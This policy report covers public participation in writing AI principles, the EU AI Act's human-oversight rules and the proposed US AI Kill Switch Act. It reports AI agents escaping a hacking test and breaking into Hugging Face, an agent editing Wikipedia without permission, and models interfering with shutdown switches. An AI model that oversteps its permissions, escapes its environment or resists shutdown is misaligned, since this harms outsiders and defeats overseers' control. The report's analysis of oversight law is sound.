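Some communities have moved from bans to disclosure. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that mathematics journals and conferences should require detailed disclosure, and that researchers should treat it as part of the research. He begins the essay by disclosing that he used a model to find examples, check facts and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. Reviewers can use these details to decide where to look for errors, which they couldn't do if he had only written "AI was used".

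### Letting the public write a model's principles

Wikipedia's editors decide what may enter Wikipedia, but not how AI models behave. Developers such as Anthropic usually write the principles for their models' behavior themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried letting members of the public write them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles written this way.

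The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants submitted 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that training could not put into effect, 275 remained.

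Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. The researchers then ranked each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement gives the smaller group some protection. Group A was nearly twice as large as group B. If 95 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B agreed with a statement, about three quarters of all participants would support it, but its consensus score would be only 0.38. The researchers kept statements that scored about 0.72 or higher. They chose this cut-off so that the public list would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list had at the time.

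About half of the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity, giving all sides of a question and accessibility for people with disabilities. They also described good behaviour to aim for more often than bad behaviour to avoid. One principle is to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans".

The researchers trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. In this kind of training, called Constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the training then favours responses like it. The two models performed much alike:

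| Measure | Public principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths problems correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use Elo points, a rating scale from chess, with a margin of about 9 points either way. A lead of 22 points means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's principles about 53 per cent of the time, a small and barely significant difference.

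The model with the public's principles had less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. In another test, its opinions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. It could be more forthcoming on factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer.

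These results show that changing the principles changed the model, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed them. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet tested whether models trained this way follow a specific principle. Participants may also have agreed with each other partly because the principles were vaguely worded. Nearly everyone can accept that an AI should be respectful, but they may disagree about what it should do when a respectful response is less honest. The experiment left the model to resolve such conflicts.

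### Who takes part, and who gets outvoted

The sample was only partly representative. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had attracted spam. A survey they cite found that 42 per cent of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT in March 2023. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race, and nobody outside the United States took part. They acknowledge that other populations might choose different principles.

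*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly answers this objection, since a large group could not impose a principle that the smaller group strongly opposed. But it protects only minorities that show up as a separate group in the votes. For example, if the 5 per cent of each group who were deaf rejected a principle that harmed them, and everyone else accepted it, its score would still be 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95).

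A better remedy than a higher threshold is to consult the most affected people separately and to set some basic rights that no vote can remove. A higher threshold would not solve the problem, because it would also let small groups block rules that protect others. The later *Chain of Alignment* (2024) combines the public's wishes with expert knowledge, which may help where a principle needs medical or legal detail.

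California tries to get a representative view by consulting people in two rounds. Engaged California, an online platform run by the state's Office of Data and Innovation, began in February 2025 with a discussion of the recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires. In May 2026 it opened a statewide discussion of how AI affects work, public services and the economy. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* explains that anyone in the state could comment in the first round, while a smaller representative group would meet for live discussions later in the year. Open comment collects experiences that the organisers might not think to ask about, but it attracts people with time and strong views. The second round can correct for that if the group sees the full range of comments. Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*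 reports that the state uses AI to turn the comments into policy recommendations, so what the group sees depends partly on the software, and someone should check which comments the software leaves out.

### When the people in charge can ignore the result

Anthropic did not have to adopt the public's principles. According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, it added one from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, but Anthropic chose which one to add. Ostrom's farmers could also change their rules when conditions changed, whereas the participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted once and had no role in checking the model afterwards.

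Engaged California is more closely connected to people with authority, though its influence is hard to measure. More than 900 people affected by the fires made over 1,300 comments, weighed 19 policy options and produced an action plan. According to an opinion piece in the Miami Herald, the plan shaped decisions on burying power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. These are common responses to wildfires, so officials might well have made the same decisions anyway.

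While the discussion of AI was still in its first month, the governor ordered state agencies to study AI's effects on jobs, according to StateScoop's *California Gov. Newsom signs executive order to prepare workforce for AI disruption*. The agencies had 180 days to recommend changes to the law on notice of mass layoffs, so they could still take residents' comments into account.

Supporters of such projects reply that taking part has value in itself. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says that it also helps residents learn how the state deals with its challenges (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That is a real benefit, but it won't satisfy someone who took part to change a policy.

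A stronger response to the concern that public input will be ignored is to publish what happened to it. A bill described in a California Legislature analysis would require Engaged California's annual report to cover who took part, what they recommended and what became of the previous year's recommendations. It would also bar outside funders from choosing topics or joining the deliberation. The bill had passed the State Assembly but still had further stages to go when democracy.community's *You Can Enroll Now in Engaged California* appeared. An AI developer could publish a similar account, listing each principle the public proposed and explaining why the developer accepted or rejected it.

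### Writing a rule and stopping a system

The participants had no power to stop the model, even if the developer adopted every principle they wrote. They had no access to the servers, no vote on the model's release and no right to have it withdrawn, so they could only have complained if it broke one of their principles.

Wikipedia's administrators had no part in designing an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, but they were able to block it in 2026 for editing without permission, as InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports. The block protected the encyclopedia but did not stop the agent, which afterwards published posts alleging discrimination against AI.

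Some open-source maintainers also address agents directly. In the contribution guide for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, the maintainers tell autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. Like any written request to stop, this works only if the agent complies, so the maintainers also need to be able to reject its code and block its account. The agent can still move on to another project. Outside its own site, a community's rules don't bind the people who could shut the agent down.

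## Laws on human override and government shutdown orders

A website's volunteers can block an AI agent's account, but only a law can require the company behind the agent to be able to stop it. A European Union law will require companies, from December 2027, to build certain AI systems so that the people using them can override or halt them. In the United States, a bill in Congress would let the federal government order a company to shut its system down. The bill was still in committee at the start of December 2026.

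### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides whether a person is creditworthy. An agent that only pays invoices would probably fall outside this category, even if the same company also used AI to screen job applicants.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online version of the text, lists what the person who oversees a system must be able to do:

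- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The "safe state" requirement rules out some stop buttons. If stopping a hiring system automatically rejected every application still in its queue, it would harm the people the law is meant to protect. A safe stop would hold those applications until a person could read them.

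Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Before the sale, the provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the customer to take, or both. Under Article 26, the customer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, the provider is probably to blame if a bank's loan software has no way to reject a recommendation, but the bank probably is if the software has one and the bank punishes staff for using it.

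The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in those settings.

Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. In a European Commission experiment, bankers and recruiters followed a biased adviser even though they could overrule it on every decision and the researchers had warned them about it. A provider could argue that such a system meets the clauses on awareness and override. A regulator could reply that the article also requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively", and that a design fails that test if its overseers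 nearly always fail. The duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a lot depends on technical standards that are still being written.

### Why the duty starts later than planned

Article 14 was due to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026, but *Article 113*, which contains the AI Act's timetable, now gives December 2, 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

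The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, nine days before the old deadline, made the change. Its main reasons were that the technical standards were late and so were the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance. This is a reasonable excuse, since a company can't easily prove that its stop procedure is good enough before anyone has defined the standard it must meet. But the delay also lets employers and lenders use high-risk systems for another 16 months without this duty. National authorities received their enforcement powers in August 2026 as planned, but they cannot enforce Article 14 until it applies.

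The AI Act also gives the European Commission a power closer to a government shutdown order. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind most chatbots and agents, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a developer that does not comply. This power suits a model that is too dangerous to sell in Europe, but it would be a slow way to stop an agent that is already attacking a target such as a hospital.

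### Earlier promises and a vetoed bill

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. The promise, which no government could enforce, covered whether to build or release a model. It did not require any means of stopping one already running, though some headlines called it a kill switch.

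California's legislature went further later that year with a bill called SB 1047. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant halting the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

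Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether their use was risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would apply to a company if three things are true:

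- The computing power used to develop its AI system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- The company operates the system and offers it to others, for example as a hosted service.
- The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test, read literally, has a gap. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the law might not cover it until 2028, by which time its developer may have replaced it. A court could avoid this by treating a company's successive models as one technology, but the definition refers to "an artificial intelligence system", which suggests a single one. The cost test could also weaken over time. If cloud prices halve, computing power that costs $150 million today will cost $75 million, and a new model that uses the same amount will fall below the threshold.

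The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct both problems, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal networks and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services. These updates are useful in a fast-moving field, but they also let one department decide whom the law covers.

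### What a covered company would have to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop its system from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
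- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

If the Secretary determines that one of these incidents has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary can therefore issue an order only after an incident, but three of the four kinds involve no minimum harm. For example, the Secretary could order a shutdown after a model tried and failed to disable its off switch, even if nobody was hurt.

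After an order, the company must preserve the model's trained parameters and activity records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.

The penalty would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it would lose far more by defying an emergency order than it could earn. But a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns about $137 million a day and might prefer to pay the penalty. The department could then ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

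### Whether it would have reached the Hugging Face attack

Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that members of Congress used the attack by OpenAI's agents to call for regulation. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so its drafters probably did not have this case in mind. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill may not have covered the attack.

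One obstacle is that the bill covers technology that a company offers to others, but OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it had never released. The department might have claimed authority over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did offer and which was responsible for a smaller part. An order to shut down only that model would have left most of the attackers running.

The other obstacle is that OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped. An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation".

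The department could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and that an environment is no longer controlled once the agents in it have broken into another company's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Since red-teaming already covers structured tests in a controlled environment, "other" could easily include tests in an uncontrolled one. A court might still refuse to read the exclusion in a way that protects a company whose test has harmed outsiders. OpenAI would at least have had a serious argument, though, and it would be bad to have to argue over a definition during an emergency.

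Suppose the bill had covered the incident. The reporting deadline would have depended on when OpenAI became "aware" of it, and the bill does not specify whose knowledge counts:

| Moment when OpenAI might have become aware | Report due |
|---|---|
| About May 26: a team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet | About June 10 |
| June 27: on-call staff trace an alert to the test | July 12 |
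| July 5: responders find an intruder in control of a shared server | July 20 |
| July 19: security staff receive another alert | August 3 |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. The government would have received a report before then only under the earliest reading of the 15-day deadline, and the leaders of OpenAI's response apparently did not know what that team knew. A 15-day deadline helps people learn from incidents but is far too slow to stop them.

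Lawmakers could fix most of this by covering models that a company uses only internally, and by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test. Covering internal models has precedents. SB 1047 would have applied before training began, and the California Legislature's *SB 53*, which became law in 2025, already requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The testing exclusion has a good purpose and should stay in some form. Without it, a company that provoked a model into resisting shutdown in a sealed laboratory would have to report its own safety research as an emergency, and might stop doing the research.

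### A legal duty and a working switch

These texts state clearly who has which powers and duties. Engineers would have to determine whether a company's shutdown switch works, and the bill does little to ensure that anyone checks in advance. The department would audit a company after an order, but the bill does not require regular drills, and the shutdown standards it calls for within 180 days would be voluntary.

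The bill also does not limit how long a company can take to shut down its agents. If the agents together take ten actions a second, they could take 36,000 more actions in a shutdown that takes an hour, and 864,000 in one that takes a day. In either case, the company could truthfully claim to be able to shut them down. The department could fix this in its rules by setting a time limit and requiring companies to demonstrate that they can meet it.

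Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises a different doubt, that clever models may copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch. In the shutdown experiments, models did sometimes interfere with a switch they could reach. This is a stronger reason to require the switch to be out of the model's reach than to have no rule, since a company without a legal duty faces the same problem.

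Article 14 has a similar weakness. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so a regulator may not discover that a stop button does not work until someone has needed to use it.

### California after the veto

In September 2026, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which calls for recommendations on independent oversight of AI companies and on emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. It lists two proposals under consideration. One would place independent experts inside the companies to verify their safety frameworks and check their evaluations. The other would require the companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced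 models.

The proposals would work better together, because an inspector who works in the building can ask a company to demonstrate the shutoff it claims to have. Inspectors inside OpenAI in June might also have heard about the message board, but only if they talked to the right team. Inspectors who spend every day at a company may also come to share its view of what is normal, as some bank examiners have.

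Newsom also signed SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney that creates a framework for independent checks on AI. The recommendations under the executive order were due in November. A governor's order can direct agencies, but requiring private companies in general to build a shutoff would normally take a new law, so California so far has at most a plan for such a requirement.

Congress could limit what California does next through another House bill, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown, so a California shutoff rule might survive even though a requirement for outside inspectors would not. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline that would instead keep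 state laws that protect people more than the federal law. The bill's new text had not appeared by the end of that month.

### Who should decide to stop a dangerous system

Supporters of giving the government power to order shutdowns point out that nobody else can overrule an AI company. "Advanced AI models should never be deployed without a reliable off switch," Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement quoted by Nextgov. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by Roll Call, says that no law currently guarantees that companies could shut down their systems.

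A company may also be able to stop a system but decide not to, because it would lose the revenue while other people bear most of the risk. Suppose stopping a system costs its company $30 million a day, and each further day of running it carries a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion disaster. If the company would pay for a tenth of the damage, its expected loss from running the system is $10 million a day (0.01 × $1 billion), so it saves money by continuing. But the expected loss to everyone is $100 million a day, so the company ought to stop. An official who answers to the public has less reason to ignore the damage that other people would bear.

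A government can also combine information from different companies. In July, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not whose agents were responsible. The agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. An agency that received reports from both companies might have connected them sooner.

Critics can point out that officials make mistakes too, and that the bill lets them act before any judge has looked at the evidence. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force during that time, and if the Secretary does not answer, the request fails. A company that earns $10 billion a year from its system would lose about $190 million in those seven days. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not require the court to decide quickly,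 though it does not prevent the court from suspending the order in the meantime.

Defenders of the bill rightly argue that an agent can do great damage in the hours it takes to find a judge, and that an order delayed until a full hearing is useless in an emergency. This justifies issuing an order before a court reviews it, but not keeping it in force indefinitely, which the bill allows because it sets no end date. The temporary restraining order is a better model. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side consents to an extension. Congress could make the Secretary's order expire in the same way unless a court renewed it.

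### Political abuse and disruption

The president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security and the two officials the Secretary must consult at will. The Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the remedy, verify that the company had complied and rule on its first appeal. A president who disliked how a chatbot answered questions about an election might press the Secretary to find that the chatbot had "concealed" an intention, a charge that is hard to disprove.

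Under the bill, a company must be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. This option makes sense because blocking one criminal's account is much less disruptive than shutting down a model for everyone, but it could also be used to cut off a journalist or an opposition campaign. The bill requires a report to Congress on every order, but it sets no deadline for the report and exempts what companies submit in confidence from freedom-of-information laws, so voters may not be able to judge whether an order was justified.

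Shutdown orders also affect the people who depend on the system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about continuity for businesses. Businesses already faced such an interruption in June, when Commerce Department export controls aimed only at foreign nationals took two Anthropic models offline for everyone until the department lifted the controls.

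Critics can cite this as evidence that a narrow order may have broad effects. Supporters can cite it too, because it shows that the government can already force a model offline under laws written for other purposes. A dedicated law could at least require milder measures where they are enough. The bill only partly does this:

| Safeguard | What the AI Kill Switch Act provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
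| Threshold | Four kinds of incident | A minimum harm for three of them |
| Least disruptive measure | Action must be "proportionate" | A duty to try milder measures first where they would work |
| Protection for dependent users | Notice once the order exists | A duty to have a backup ready |
| Time limit | None | An end date for the order |
| Appeal to the department | An answer within five days | A reviewer other than the Secretary |
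| Appeal to a court | A petition within 60 days | A deadline for the court |

The department would have to consider graduated measures when it writes its rules, including slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. But the department could consider these things and still leave them out of the rules. Making the graduated measures compulsory would have few drawbacks and would address much of the concern about disruption.

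### Models beyond the government's reach

A shutdown order works only if the company receiving it can shut the model down. In an August interview on CNBC, Lieu argued for passing the bill this year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. Closed-weight models are easier to shut down because they run on servers belonging to their developers or the developers' partners, but no developer can switch off downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

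The bill does reach some of those copies, because it applies to anyone who operates a covered system and offers it to others, whether or not they developed it. An American cloud company that earned $500 million a year by hosting a Chinese open-weight model could therefore receive an order, even though the Chinese developer would probably ignore one. The bill would not cover a small host or a criminal running the model in private.

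Critics also worry that strict domestic rules would push customers towards foreign or open-weight models, over which the government has less control. The bill's high thresholds reduce this risk, because most American developers would never reach them. A power that covers only the largest hosted systems is still worth having if those systems are the most capable and most widely used, but its value will fall as freely available models catch up.

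### The bills at the end of 2026

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the short session after the November elections. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, it lapses and a member has to introduce it again.

The Senate has its own kill switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. In September its sponsor, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, asked to advance it by unanimous consent. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the attempt failed. A single senator can block such a request, so the failure does not show how a majority would vote. Moran has also introduced a narrower measure, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents but would not give anyone the power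 to order a shutdown.

Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic Caucus in January, and he expects his party's control of the House to bring more hearings and votes on AI, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026). Before the end of the year, he plans to release a separate bill on testing and disclosure, with federal standards that states could strengthen. If he has to reintroduce the AI Kill Switch Act, he could write a version that covers a company's internal tests.
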